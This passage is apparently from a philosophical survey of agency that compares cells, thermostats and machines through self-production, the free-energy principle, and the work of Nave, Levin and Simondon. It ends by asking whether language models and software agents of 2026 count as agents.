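A small model shows what follows from this. Let *M* be the amount of intact membrane, and suppose that:

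rate of change of *M* = *M*² / (1 + *M*²) − 0.4*M*

The first term represents rebuilding. It is very low when *M* is small, because a leaky membrane loses the molecules that metabolism needs, and it levels off when *M* is large, because food arrives at a limited rate. The second term represents decay, at 0.4 per hour. The two balance when *M* is 2. If an injury reduces *M* to 1, rebuilding (0.5) is faster than decay (0.4) and the membrane recovers. If *M* drops below 0.5, decay is faster and *M* falls to zero.

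If the food runs out, the first term disappears, and *M* drops from 2 to about 0.6 in three hours and about 0.4 in four. The cell recovers if food returns after three hours, but after four hours it dies even if food returns. A thermostat, by contrast, works as before when the power comes back, even after four years, because its casing, sensor and wires don't depend on its activity.

The model cell also regulates, since *M* returns to 2 after an injury much as a heated room returns to 20 degrees. But a thermostat regulates the air around it, while the cell regulates part of itself, its membrane. The cell can't regulate anything without its membrane, so a large enough failure of control destroys the cell.

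However, cells and thermostats differ in precariousness only by degree. A thermostat's contacts corrode over decades, and a frozen cell can survive for many years without any activity, as human embryos do, because freezing stops decay as well as metabolism. The clearer difference is that a cell repairs itself, whereas a thermostat never replaces a corroded contact.

### Structures that maintain one another

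A candle flame is precarious too. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and if someone blows it out, fresh wax will not relight it. Few people would call a flame an agent, so the biological account needs a further condition.

The theoretical biologists Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio supplied one in 2015. They call a structure a constraint if it channels a process without being used up while the process runs. A pipe does this for water. An enzyme does it for a chemical reaction, because it speeds up the reaction repeatedly and comes out unchanged, although it breaks down over days. In a closure of constraints, the processes that these structures channel also maintain the structures. In a cell, for instance, the membrane holds the enzymes together, some enzymes make fats from food, and the fats repair the membrane.

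The candle fails this condition. The wick and the column of wax channel fuel to the flame, but a person made them and the flame uses them up. A thermostat also fails, because the electric current its sensor and switch channel is never used to make a sensor or a switch. An engineer can apply the condition to any device by listing the structures that channel its energy and asking what replaces each one when it wears out.

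A system much simpler than a cell might count as producing and maintaining itself. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) describe a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen. Its molecules help to produce one another, and a by-product forms a shell that keeps them together. If the shell breaks where raw materials are available, the molecules make more of themselves and a new shell. The paper describes the autogen in enough detail for chemists to try to build one, and presents it as a simple form of purpose. The definition of closure doesn't require a system to have evolved, so a built one could qualify.

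### Can a steady state have a history?

Friston and some of his colleagues say that their mathematics already covers self-production, or autopoiesis. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced that term in the 1970s for a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer rejected the claim that the mathematics covers autopoiesis in a 2022 response from the enactive school, which treats cognition as something living bodies do to maintain themselves.

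The first objection is that a thing can last and keep its shape without being autopoietic. A crystal does both, but it does not keep regenerating the processes that formed it. Friston's equations assume that the Markov blanket exists and do not require any process in the system to build it.

A Markov blanket also differs from the separation a cell maintains. Viruses, radiation and gravity reach a cell's interior, often without the cell regulating them, and the cell usually survives. Bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR that cuts up viral DNA after it enters the cell. This helps keep the bacterium distinct from its surroundings, although it does not work at the boundary.

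Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer object mainly to the assumption of a steady state. In the versions of the principle they examined, the long-run share of time that a system spends in each state stays constant. A heated room fits this assumption because it has much the same spread of temperatures every January, but a caterpillar doesn't, because it turns into a butterfly and starts to fly.

A description with constant probabilities also fails to fit a person who learns to drive, because it leaves out the history of how she changes. Before her lessons, she has no standard as a driver for how far to stay behind the car in front. Afterwards she has one that she can meet or miss, and she acquired it through her own activity. Di Paolo and his co-authors consider such changes normal in living things. An organism stays alive by changing how it responds to its surroundings, and each change can affect what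 it is able to do next and what counts as doing it well.

Di Paolo and his co-authors consider two ways to keep the assumption of a steady state. The first treats a whole life as a single steady state that includes many smaller ones, such as working and sleeping. But the person would then have to move between them with fixed frequencies, which suits a routine better than taking up a new activity. The second allows many short steady states without fixing the whole set in advance, but it doesn't explain what happens between them, which is when the learning takes place. They say they have shown an incompatibility with the principle in its current form and have not ruled out every possible version.

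The path-based version of the principle avoids part of the problem because it assigns probabilities to whole histories. Van Es and Kirchhoff add that the steady state was always an approximation over a chosen period, such as the 24 hours of a body's daily cycle, though they leave open whether the mathematics could handle a change as drastic as a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. The critics can reply that one must know the possible histories before assigning them probabilities, and that nobody can list them for a living thing. But we may be unable to list them only because we know so little about organisms.

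Machines as well as organisms can be shaped by their history. Some thermostats learn when the occupants are at home and adjust their own targets accordingly. Because these targets depend on the thermostat's past, two identical thermostats will behave differently after a year in different houses. Their behaviour also doesn't settle into constant probabilities if the occupants keep changing their habits. So if organisms differ in kind from such machines, it must be because organisms build themselves.

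### Nave's argument

The philosopher Kathryn Nave has developed that reason in the most detail. Her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), compares a living cell with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors and keeps about five thousand miles of power lines at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and brings in reserves before they are needed. Ashby took survival to mean only stability under disturbance, so he would have seen no difference in kind between the centre and an organism.

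The centre even depends on its own success, because if it fails, the country loses power, and the centre stops too once its backup generators run out. But its transistors and copper wires stay intact, so it can carry on as before when the power returns. A cell without energy loses the parts it would need to start again. The centre's activity sustains further activity, as when rain feeds rivers and evaporation feeds the rain. Nave argues that a cell's activity also keeps the cell in existence.

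| System | Needs its own activity to keep running | Parts soon decay without that activity | Makes the structures that channel its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Grid control centre | Yes, in a long blackout | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows why Nave prefers closure of constraints to the older enactive idea of processes that depend on one another. The older idea is so broad that it includes the water cycle.

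Her book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), uses this to argue against Friston. According to Nave, the free-energy principle reduces the drive to survive to the rule that a living system must keep showing the same most likely pattern of activity. Any stable object follows this rule, including a stone. Nave says that as this became obvious, supporters stopped claiming to explain the purposes of living things and began using the principle to argue that these purposes are nothing special. She thinks this is backwards, because the principle describes stability and so misses what makes organisms different, which is that they are intrinsically unstable and have to keep remaking themselves.

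She is right about the logic. A kitchen scale gives the same reading for a kilogram of gold and a kilogram of lead, even though they are different metals. Similarly, a description that fits both stones and cells cannot show whether cells have purposes.

Reviewers in *Perception* and *History and Philosophy of the Life Sciences* praised Nave's book for its account of the principle's limits. One can accept those limits and still question her emphasis on instability. A defender of Friston could say that an organism's molecules come and go while its temperature, blood sugar and shape stay within narrow ranges, and that the principle describes these ranges. Nave's answer, in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), is that organisms continually destroy and rebuild even their boundaries, so no stable blanket belongs to the organism itself. But replacing material is not enough to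 set organisms apart, because a fountain also keeps a boundary while all its water changes. Nave needs the further point that an organism makes the structures that do the replacing.

She also holds that no fixed set of equations could lay out in advance everything an organism might do. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue similarly in *What Drives the Brain?* that an organism has to become partly disorganised before it can reorganise in ways that nobody could have specified beforehand. On this account, closure requires only that the structures an organism has at a given time keep one another going, so its organisation can change during its life. This is close to Simondon's view that living things maintain themselves while remaining metastable.

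### Jaeger on algorithms

Jaeger, the biologist who thinks Levin exaggerates the role of bioelectric fields, has applied the idea of self-production to artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), he argues that algorithms are not agents and will not become agents, for three reasons:

- An organism makes itself and so has goals of its own, while someone outside an algorithm supplies its target.
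- An organism's "program" cannot be separated from its body, while engineers build computers to keep software and hardware apart.
- An organism lives in a large world, where most problems come without a clear definition, while an algorithm works in a small world where every problem has one.

A list of instructions is not an agent, whether it is an algorithm or a genome printed on paper. The question is whether a machine running the algorithm could be one. Such a machine is as physical as a cell, and it can meet problems that its programmers never defined. A robot's camera, for example, can produce only a fixed set of images, but the set is so large that nobody could list all the situations they might show.

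As the racing greyhounds showed, a goal's outside origin doesn't settle who owns it either. Jaeger would answer that a greyhound's body makes and maintains whatever carries its urge to chase. His case therefore rests on the separation of software from hardware. In an ordinary computer, a running program does nothing to make or repair the chip it runs on. That is a good reason to deny that the program produces itself, but engineers could build computers differently.

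A program might produce itself only inside a simulation. Beer has studied such a case in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a pattern of five squares that re-forms one step further along the diagonal every four turns. Each square comes on because of its neighbours, and if someone switches one off, the glider usually breaks up. The glider is a useful toy model of a self-producing system, but the computer does all the physical work and would keep running if the glider vanished. Similarly, if a computer calculates *M* for the model membrane above, the computer is unharmed when *M* falls to zero.

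### Do only self-producers have goals?

Suppose that organisms produce themselves and today's machines do not. It doesn't yet follow that machines have no goals. The argument for that conclusion has roughly this form:

1. A goal is a system's own only if reaching or missing it makes a difference to the system itself.
2. It makes such a difference only if the system's existence depends on what it does.
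3. Only self-producing systems depend on their activity in the required way.
4. Therefore only self-producing systems have goals of their own.

The first premise is plausible and close to Jonas's objection to the cyberneticians. The third is a matter of definition once closure of constraints has excluded flames and control centres, so the argument depends mostly on the second.

Requiring an agent to produce and maintain itself gives a standard of success that no observer chooses, since a human body at 10 degrees can no longer rebuild itself. It also excludes the doorstop, whose existence doesn't depend on anything it does. No other proposal so far explains as clearly how things could go well or badly for a system regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

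But this shows only that self-production is one way for something to be at stake, and there may be others. Every undisputed agent produces itself, but that doesn't show that agents must, since every undisputed agent also contains carbon and few people think that goals require carbon.

Many goals also have little to do with survival. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream to breed and then die. A hunger striker puts a political aim ahead of her own life. If goals matter to a system only because the system's existence is at stake, it is hard to see why these goals matter so much to the salmon and the striker.

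The enactive school answers that habits maintain themselves too. Each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next, and if a smoker stops for long enough, the craving fades. On this view, the goal of smoking serves the habit, not the body. This account of smoking is believable, but it weakens the argument against machines. If a pattern of behaviour can have goals because it keeps itself going, anyone making that argument has to explain why a pattern of behaviour in a machine could not.

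The smoker's habit does need a living body, but that doesn't show that wanting always needs one. People also need a living body to do arithmetic, and calculators do it without one. To test whether wanting is different, suppose surgeons could replace a woman's neurons one by one with parts that do the same job and never wear out. Levin uses hybrids to argue against any sharp line, but the question here is only whether her goals depend on her precariousness. If they do, her wish to see her children should fade as the durable parts accumulate, even if she still plans visits and cries when they fall through. Nobody has done the operation, so perhaps it would fade, but the fact that cells rebuild themselves is not a reason to think so.

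Nave says that the failure of Friston's principle does not prove her own side right, and that her side must still show why self-production makes organisms alone into agents. Her thesis concludes that only systems with closure of constraints have their own existence as the goal of their operations. This claim is narrower than the conclusion of the argument above, and better supported. A chess machine that does nothing to keep itself in existence can hardly have its own existence as a goal, but it might still have the goal of winning.

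### Adding closure to the free-energy account

If self-production does matter, one could add it to Friston's framework or build it into machines. Van Es and Kirchhoff propose adding it to the framework by describing an organism as a network of parts, each with its own Markov blanket, that make one another's existence possible under precarious conditions. A pebble fails this test because it contains no such network.

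The addition answers the stone objection, but a Markov blanket only specifies which variables are independent of which others, not whether one part produces another. In the small model of a cell, someone could treat *M* as having an expected value of 2 and describe the cell as acting to keep *M* near that value. The same description would fit a thermostat with a target of 2. The cell differs from the thermostat in that *M* also appears in the rebuilding term, because the membrane is needed for its own repair.

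The mutual dependence between the parts therefore counts as self-production only if it is a physical fact that an experimenter can check by stopping one process and seeing whether the others run down. Adding this condition lets the free-energy account separate cells from pebbles and thermostats. But the condition comes from the enactive school, and it would separate them just as well without the free-energy account.

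### Computers that can die

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) propose a computer whose program cannot be separated from the physical material that runs it, so whatever the system has learned is lost when the hardware fails. An ordinary program is "immortal" in the sense that anyone can copy it to another machine when the first one breaks.

Ororbia and Friston's case is partly about energy. In a conventional computer, moving data between the processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic itself. A device that computes inside its own memory, as a brain does, would avoid much of that energy use. Their other argument, about agency, is that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to persisting in surroundings that could destroy the agent.

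However, a system can be impossible to copy without producing itself. An old mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms and breaks the circuit. Its "program" is the shape of the strip, which no one can download, and the calibration is lost when the strip snaps. By the first part of the definition, this thermostat and the Watt governor are both mortal computers.

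Ororbia and Friston also say that a living system has to assemble and maintain itself, and this is the requirement that matters. A chip that learned in its own material would meet it only if its computing also helped to replace that material as it wore out. If a technician replaced the worn parts, the chip would be mortal but would not produce itself. A chip that monitored its own temperature and slowed down when it got too hot, as many ordinary processors already do, would not meet the requirement either, because it would only be controlling one more variable.

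### Artificial agents with bodies that fail

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, suggest giving artificial agents two features of living bodies. The first is that the world can damage the agent's sensors, limbs and even the rule it uses to choose actions. For example, a simulated agent might have to find some resource to keep its sight sharp. The second is mortality, which means that the agent can enter states from which it can never recover, and nobody resets it.

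They expect such an agent to develop a drive to keep its options open, which they measure by "empowerment", or how much its actions influence what happens next. In a simple world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. On an open grid with four possible moves, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment drops to about 1.6 bits. In a terminal state, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period will therefore avoid dying. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it may also learn to protect others on whom its own future options depend.

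This is still a research programme rather than a result. It would give an agent something to lose, which a thermostat lacks. But a thing can be breakable without producing itself, as a car is. If the agent lives in a simulation, its "health" is a number that the program is written to keep above zero. The programmers also wrote the rule that the agent dies at zero, and they could delete that rule without changing anything else about the agent. A cell has no such separate rule, because its death follows from the way its parts work.

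A physical robot would come closer, because its joints wear out. It still wouldn't produce itself by driving to a charger, which only regulates its battery level, or by fitting spare parts from a human factory. It would have to make its own replacement parts, including replacements for the tools that make them and the controller that directs the work. This standard is very demanding for a single robot. An automated factory that made its own machine tools, motors and chips from raw materials might meet it first, and each robot inside would then be a component of the self-producing system, more like an enzyme in a cell than a whole organism.

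## Is this the equivalence that Simondon rejected?

Friston's principle grew out of cybernetics and keeps its analogy between organisms and machines, but it puts both in a class so wide that it includes stones. Levin comes closer to what Simondon rejected because he places thermostats and people on one scale, but he denies that "machine" is a kind of thing. Neither framework simply repeats the cybernetic equivalence, though both still have gaps when judged by Simondon's four tests.

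### The line from Ashby

Histories of predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input, usually begin with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who described perception as inference. Seth (2015), in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, starts with Ashby instead, because Helmholtz said little about action. In Ashby's account, an organism must keep certain essential variables, such as blood sugar, within limits. One feedback loop corrects them, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. If that loop fails, a second loop changes the first until the variables are back in range. Ashby's homeostat did this by switching its wiring.

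Ashby also argued that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the system it controls. A heater with an on-off switch can deal with cold but not a heatwave, because it has no state that cools. Conant and Ashby developed this idea in their theorem about good regulators, and Seth connects it to the generative model in Friston's principle. On this reading, animals perceive to keep their bodies in range, and an accurate picture of the world matters only as far as it helps them do this.

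Friston accepts the connection to cybernetics. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston link generative models to "early cybernetic ideas of predictive control". Colombo and Wright also trace the free-energy principle's idea of survival to cybernetics. Friston, like Ashby, takes survival to mean staying within a narrow region of possible states.

But Seth's claim is about brains. He leaves aside the broader versions of the principle, in which, for example, a fish's body counts as a model of the water it swims in. Simondon rejected an equivalence between all organisms and all self-regulating machines, so the origins of a brain theory do not show that anyone has revived that equivalence.

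### What has changed since the homeostat

A thermostat has only a target, while a system with a generative model also has probabilities for what caused its readings and what its actions will do. In Seth's example, an animal whose blood sugar is falling can burn stored fat or look for food, and the choice depends partly on whether food is available. The homeostat could only try wirings at random. If just one of its 390,625 wirings had worked, it would have needed that many attempts on average, but a machine that could predict the effect of each wiring could have chosen the right one first.

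This is an advance only where a system actually contains such a model. Seth notes that cybernetics never required one. He thinks explicit inference is useful when one sensation can have many causes and one cause can produce many sensations.

Recent work is also about systems within systems instead of a single device. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, describes organisms as made of parts that are competent in their own surroundings. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, give the example of tadpoles that swim in a circle as a group, which keeps water flowing past their gills. Meanwhile, each tadpole competes with the others, the organs of its face move towards the positions they will have in the frog, and its cells regulate their own chemistry. The homeostat, by contrast, had four interacting regulators that were all alike and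 on one level.

The evidence has changed too. The cyberneticians compared organisms with devices that people had built and already understood. Levin starts from tissue that alters itself, as in flatworms that keep regrowing two heads after a three-day drug treatment, and asks whether engineers could build things that do the same.

### One description for many kinds of thing

The best evidence for calling Friston's framework a revival of cybernetics comes from two 2026 papers. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* describes cybernetics as neutral about what a system is made of. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* describes active inference in nearly the same way, as making claims about the form adaptive behaviour must take "irrespective of the substrate".

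Simondon objected only when people went beyond that kind of neutrality and concluded that things described by the same scheme are the same kind of thing. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and his co-workers do not draw that conclusion. They compare their principle to the principle of least action in physics, and call it a general description of things "defined in a particular way". The principle of least action applies to both a thrown ball and a planet without implying that they are the same kind of thing.

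Friston's class is also much wider than the cyberneticians', which left out clocks and guns. His principle covers stones, and the Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* lists a 2022 article by Friston, Levin and two colleagues that applies it to "generic quantum systems". Any similarity the principle shows between an organism and a machine therefore also holds between an organism and a stone. Simondon could have accepted that without giving up any of the differences he cared about.

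Some writing on free energy does go further. Colombo and Wright point out that Friston has claimed brains themselves represent probabilities and make inferences, not just that scientists can describe them that way. They warn against "speculative metaphysics", meaning drawing conclusions about the nature of life and mind from the models scientists happen to use. Simondon's objection to cybernetics applies to anyone who does this.

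### What Levin means by "machine"

In 2021, Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, and Levin began with a fairly ordinary definition of a machine as a device that someone has built on rational principles, which let people predict its behaviour to some degree. They then argued that many of the supposed differences between organisms and machines hold only for old machines. Engineers now use programs that imitate natural selection to produce jet engines and robots, so a machine's design need not come from anyone's foresight. Like organisms, these machines are often inefficient and full of overlapping parts. Some machines can print and assemble almost all of their own parts.

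Bongard and Levin grant one real difference between organisms and robots. In an organism, the parts at every level have their own goals and sometimes defect from the whole, as cancer cells do. Robots are rarely built like this. Bongard and Levin expect engineers to build such robots soon, but they offer no principle that guarantees it. They argue only that there is no deep reason why engineers should fail.

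By 2025, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin had come to treat words such as "machine" as proposals for how to deal with a system rather than as names for kinds of thing. An orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a body as a machine, but a psychotherapist does not. Levin rejects the slogan that living things are not machines, and calls the opposite claim "equally wrong". He adds that built things are not machines either, if the word implies that we already know everything they can do. *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, by Levin and Watson, takes a similar position, rejecting both mindless mechanism and a sharp division between machine and mind.

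Levin's essays have sometimes used the older language. The introduction to *Machine Life* calls living things "remarkable, agential, morally-important machines", which sounds like a claim about what they are. On the 2025 account, however, there is no kind "machine" to which organisms and thermostats could both belong, so he cannot be asserting the cybernetic equivalence.

Bardin (2021), in *Simondon Contra New Materialism*, points to another difference. Descartes separated human reason from animal bodies, which he considered automata. Simondon complained that later scientists rejected this separation but kept the idea of the automaton and applied it to people as well. Levin goes in the other direction, extending goals and memory from people down to cells and simple algorithms. He avoids that complaint but invites another of Simondon's, about people who talk of machines as though they had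 souls.

Treating "machine" as only a way of dealing with something also overlooks that a method works or fails partly because of what the thing is like. A surgeon can mend a broken leg with a metal pin, and a carpenter can mend a table leg the same way. But the surgeon relies on the bone to heal around the pin, which wood can't do whichever set of tools one prefers.

### Nicholson's objection

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, builds an argument on differences like this one. He grants that organisms and machines both obey natural laws, turn energy into work, and have parts that operate together towards some end. But like Jonas, he distinguishes a machine, which serves its maker's or user's ends, from an organism, which acts on its own behalf.

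Nicholson borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. The pump in an air conditioner helps the machine work, and the machine is good for its owner. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, but the elephant does not in turn serve the good of anything else. Nicholson concludes that a machine as a whole has a function, while an organism does not, although its organs do. A farmer can give an ox the function of pulling a plough, but Nicholson regards that function as something people add.

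For Nicholson, the difference comes from how the parts relate to the whole. A machine's parts exist before the machine does, and someone outside it decides when to replace them, whereas an organism's parts produce and maintain one another. Nave relies on much the same fact, and neither argument shows that only self-producing things can have ends.

Because Ashby's systems reorganise themselves to preserve internal norms, *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* places them closer to Nicholson's organisms than one might expect. In the homeostat, however, Ashby chose the norms. The machines that print their own parts come closer to refuting Nicholson, but they don't succeed, because printing the parts for a copy does not keep the original machine going.

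Nicholson and Levin agree more than their titles suggest. Nicholson thinks it useful to compare organisms with machines, because the comparison turns facts about machines into testable hypotheses about organisms, as the 1943 comparison between unstable steering and a patient's swinging hand did. He rejects the comparison only as a theory of what organisms are. Levin doesn't want such a theory, so they disagree about whether anything is left to explain once all the useful comparisons have been made, and the healing bone suggests that something is.

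### Neither mechanism nor organicism

Simondon's complaint about Descartes would apply directly to Friston if the free-energy principle treated organisms as assemblies of parts. Colombo and Wright argue that the principle fits neither this mechanist approach nor its rival, organicism.

Mechanists explain what a system does by identifying its parts and what each part contributes. The free-energy principle identifies no parts. Its supporters can add some, such as brain areas that exchange predictions and errors. A mechanist will answer that these parts, rather than the principle, then provide the explanation, and that they cannot be the general mechanism because bacteria have no brain areas. In *Incorporating (variational) free energy models into mechanisms*, Piekarski is more hopeful about combining the principle with mechanistic explanation.

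Organicists explain living things by the organisation and history of the whole organism. Like Di Paolo and his co-authors, they object to the assumption of a steady state. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman points out that life will never make all the possible proteins of even 200 amino acids, because the 20 kinds of amino acid can form about 10²⁶⁰ of them. Living things have made only a tiny fraction of these, so what they have done so far need not resemble an average over everything they could do.

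Colombo and Wright recommend keeping all three approaches because they serve different aims. By their analysis, the free-energy principle classifies things without looking inside them, as did the 1943 method that Simondon criticised, but it does not treat an organism as put together from ready-made parts.

### The four tests

Simondon died in 1989, before either framework existed. The verdicts in this table are therefore inferences from the writings of Simondon, Friston and Levin, none of whom reached these conclusions himself.

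| Simondon's test | Friston's principle | Levin's continuum |
|---|---|---|
| The system goes on forming itself | Does not require it | Does not require it, though the tissues he studies do it |
| It changes its own structure and its problem | Allows it within a given set of models | Regenerating tissue seems to do it |
| It keeps and uses its metastability | Covers moves between states listed in advance | Flatworms seem to do it, but Levin describes them by their targets |
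| Signals have meaning for the system | Past signals can change the effect of later ones | Measures what works for an outsider |

*Forms of Life* (2023) quotes Simondon's phrase "the theatre of individuation" for the way living things keep forming. Friston's principle takes a thing's boundary and usual states for granted. Levin's scale ranks a finished device and a growing embryo by the same standard. The jet engines that programs evolve show that a program can take over some of the inventor's work, but unlike a living thing, the engine stops forming once someone has built it. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026), which draws on Simondon to discuss language models, calls it unwarranted to treat every exchange with such a model as individuation in his sense.

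Active inference lets a system change more than its estimates. Seth describes a robot that had several competing models of its own body and chose the movements most likely to show which was right. This is a clear improvement on the homeostat, but the models described the robot's body and did not set its aims, so the robot revised its answer to a problem without revising the problem itself.

Levin's flatworms appear to do both. What counted as a complete worm changed without anyone specifying a second head, whereas a thermostat's owner has to choose its new setting. The drug caused the change, but Simondon never said that living things change without a cause. The result is good evidence about living matter, which he had always expected to pass this test. A similar result would count against him only if it came from something people had built.

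Metastability is harder to reconcile with Friston's theory. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) quotes Simondon's view that earlier thinkers could not describe individuation because they knew only stable equilibrium. Friston's steady state is not an equilibrium in the physicist's sense, because it needs a constant flow of energy. But the energy serves to preserve an existing form, as in an example that Colombo and Wright take from a 2007 paper by Friston and Klaas Stephan. An ordinary snowflake drifts about until it melts. An imaginary snowflake with wings flies to wherever it is cold enough and keeps its shape, so Friston and Stephan count its behaviour as adaptive. In Simondon's terms, the winged snowflake is a crystal that has finished forming and now maintains itself.

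The mathematics can represent metastability to some extent. Suppose that, over a very long time, a tiny sample of cold water is frozen about 95% of the time, liquid 5% of the time and halfway between 0.03% of the time. The surprisals are 0.05, 3.0 and 8.1. If surprisal is plotted as height, the liquid state is a shallow dip, the frozen state is a deeper one, and there is a ridge between them. A speck of ice helps the water over the ridge. This describes supercooled water fairly well, but the frozen state and its probability were specified from the beginning. Simondon thought living things invent structures that were not specified in advance, and remain able to invent more.

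The flatworms illustrate Simondon's idea well. The cut that brings out a second head in a normal-looking worm acts like the speck in cold water, except that the worm can regrow repeatedly. Levin's stored target explains what the worm returns to after an injury, but metastability better describes its capacity to become something else.

Whether signals mean anything to a system depends on which version of Simondon's test one uses. In the version that an engineer could check, what the system takes in must change how it takes in the next signal. A program that follows Bayes' rule does this. With the medical test described earlier, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to 6%, and a second, independent positive result raises it to 29%. The two signals are identical, but the second raises the probability more because of the first. Even a cheap computer can run such a program,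 though a tape recorder cannot. The program passes only in part, because its rule and its list of possible diseases stay the same.

*A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept* (Erkan, 2021) connects this test to the later history of cybernetics by reading Simondon's criticism of Wiener as a forerunner of second-order cybernetics, in which Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe tied information to the way a living system produces itself. The essay uses Simondon to examine predictive processing and deep-learning programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, because critics describe such programs as black boxes. The journal corrected and republished the essay after finding a few unreferenced sentences too similar to other work.

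In Erkan's reading, Simondon is more a reformer of cybernetics than an opponent. Bardin supports this, reporting that in the 1950s Simondon set out to "reform" Wiener's concept of information. This reading also complicates the idea of a revival, because there was more than one cybernetics to revive. Friston's principle owes most to Ashby. Levin still adapts a diagram from the 1943 paper, but in the 2025 essay he also places Varela and Maturana in his own tradition.

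Even so, Levin's scale of persuadability mostly measures what works for the person outside the system, not what a signal means to the system. Bongard and Levin do touch on meaning when they discuss hybrids of living brain tissue and machine-learning programs. They say the living tissue houses "symbol grounding", the link between symbols and the things they stand for. That gives the tissue the role of living interpreter of the machine, which Simondon gave to people.

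## Do today's AI systems count as agents by these standards?

The best software agents of 2026 correct their errors, predict the results of their actions and change course when someone explains what is wrong, so they count as agents by standards based on these abilities. They fail standards that require a system to produce itself or to have goals that nobody gave it. Several other standards leave the question open, often because the answer depends on the system.

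### Which system is the candidate?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities, stay the same while it generates text.

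A language model's weights alone are an inactive file on a disk. A running conversation consists of the weights in use and a growing text, which holds its only record of what has happened. A software agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that its outputs act on files, programs or websites and the results return to it. It can also save notes and read them days later.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find it hard to say which of these is "the system". They also mention the hardware, which operates the same way whatever it computes. They compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs. Engineers give models similar aids, such as stored summaries, prompts to plan first or check their work, tools, and other models to work with.

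Where to look for goals depends on whether the candidate agent is the model's weights or a single conversation. The same weights can run as a chess opponent in one conversation and a proofreader in another. Winning the game is then a goal of the first conversation, not of the weights. A goal of the weights would have to show up across very different conversations.

### Where would the Markov blanket lie?

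Each candidate has a different boundary. The last row of this table comes from *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), which considers a series of models over several years.

| Candidate | Sensory states | Active states |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on a disk | None | None |
| Conversation | The user's messages | The model's replies |
| Software agent | Files, error messages, web pages | Commands and edits |
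| Series of models | The text they train on | What they write, and so what people do with it |

A conversation with a language model easily meets the path-based definition of a blanket. Someone with the model's weights and a full record of the text that went in and out can recompute its internal activity, apart from small rounding differences. Learning the user's mood would tell that person nothing more about the model. This boundary is cleaner than any cell's, but a pocket calculator's is just as clean if someone records every key press.

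The model also reads its own replies, because each token it produces goes straight back into its input. A conversation therefore fails Friston's condition for a "strange" particle, although a thermostat meets that condition. Kulveit and colleagues compare the model to a person with delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

### Simulating a system and being one

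Wiese and Friston (2021) distinguish between systems that merely simulate conscious beings and systems that are conscious. A similar question arises about agency. If a computer runs a complete simulation of a bacterium that minimises free energy, does the simulated bacterium act, or does the computer only work out what a bacterium would do?

A bacterium's membrane physically separates its inside from its outside, and the two affect each other through it. When an ordinary computer simulates a bacterium, the inside, membrane and outside are numbers in memory. These numbers don't act on each other directly, because the processor has to fetch them, calculate new values and put them back. The simulated membrane therefore separates nothing in the hardware. Similarly, an electrician can take a thermostat off the wall and connect it to another heater, but can't cut out the memory cells that represent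 a simulated thermostat and connect them to a heater.

Organisms also differ from most computers in that their computations depend on their particular bodies, use little energy and help keep them alive. The first two differences don't seem to matter for agency, since an agent could still act if its program could be copied and it used a lot of energy. The third is close to the requirement of self-production.

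Whether the causal difference matters depends on what agency is. If agency consists of comparing possible futures and choosing one, a program that does this is an agent, because a comparison in a memory chip is still a comparison, just as a program that beats someone at chess has really won. But if agency consists of keeping oneself in existence, simulating it is not enough, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet.

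*The Problem of Meaning* argues that minimising expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own, so that information would mean something to the agent and not only to its users. It also considers the objection that such an agent might only model autonomy without having it, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent.

A software agent has a stronger claim to agency than the simulated bacterium because its surroundings are real. For example, it can permanently destroy a photograph by deleting the only copy.

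### Do language models only predict?

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and two colleagues contrast language models with living things. They accept that brains and generative AI both contain generative models. But an organism stays alive by acting, so its model has to capture and control what its actions will lead it to sense, and each action also tests the model. They call the models that generative AI learns "passive", and argue that learning through action is essential to genuine understanding.

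A child learns what "heavy" means partly by lifting things, while a language model learns it from what people have written about lifting them. *Shared worlds, shared minds* takes the same view and points out that even looking involves action, because people typically move their eyes before they see something new.

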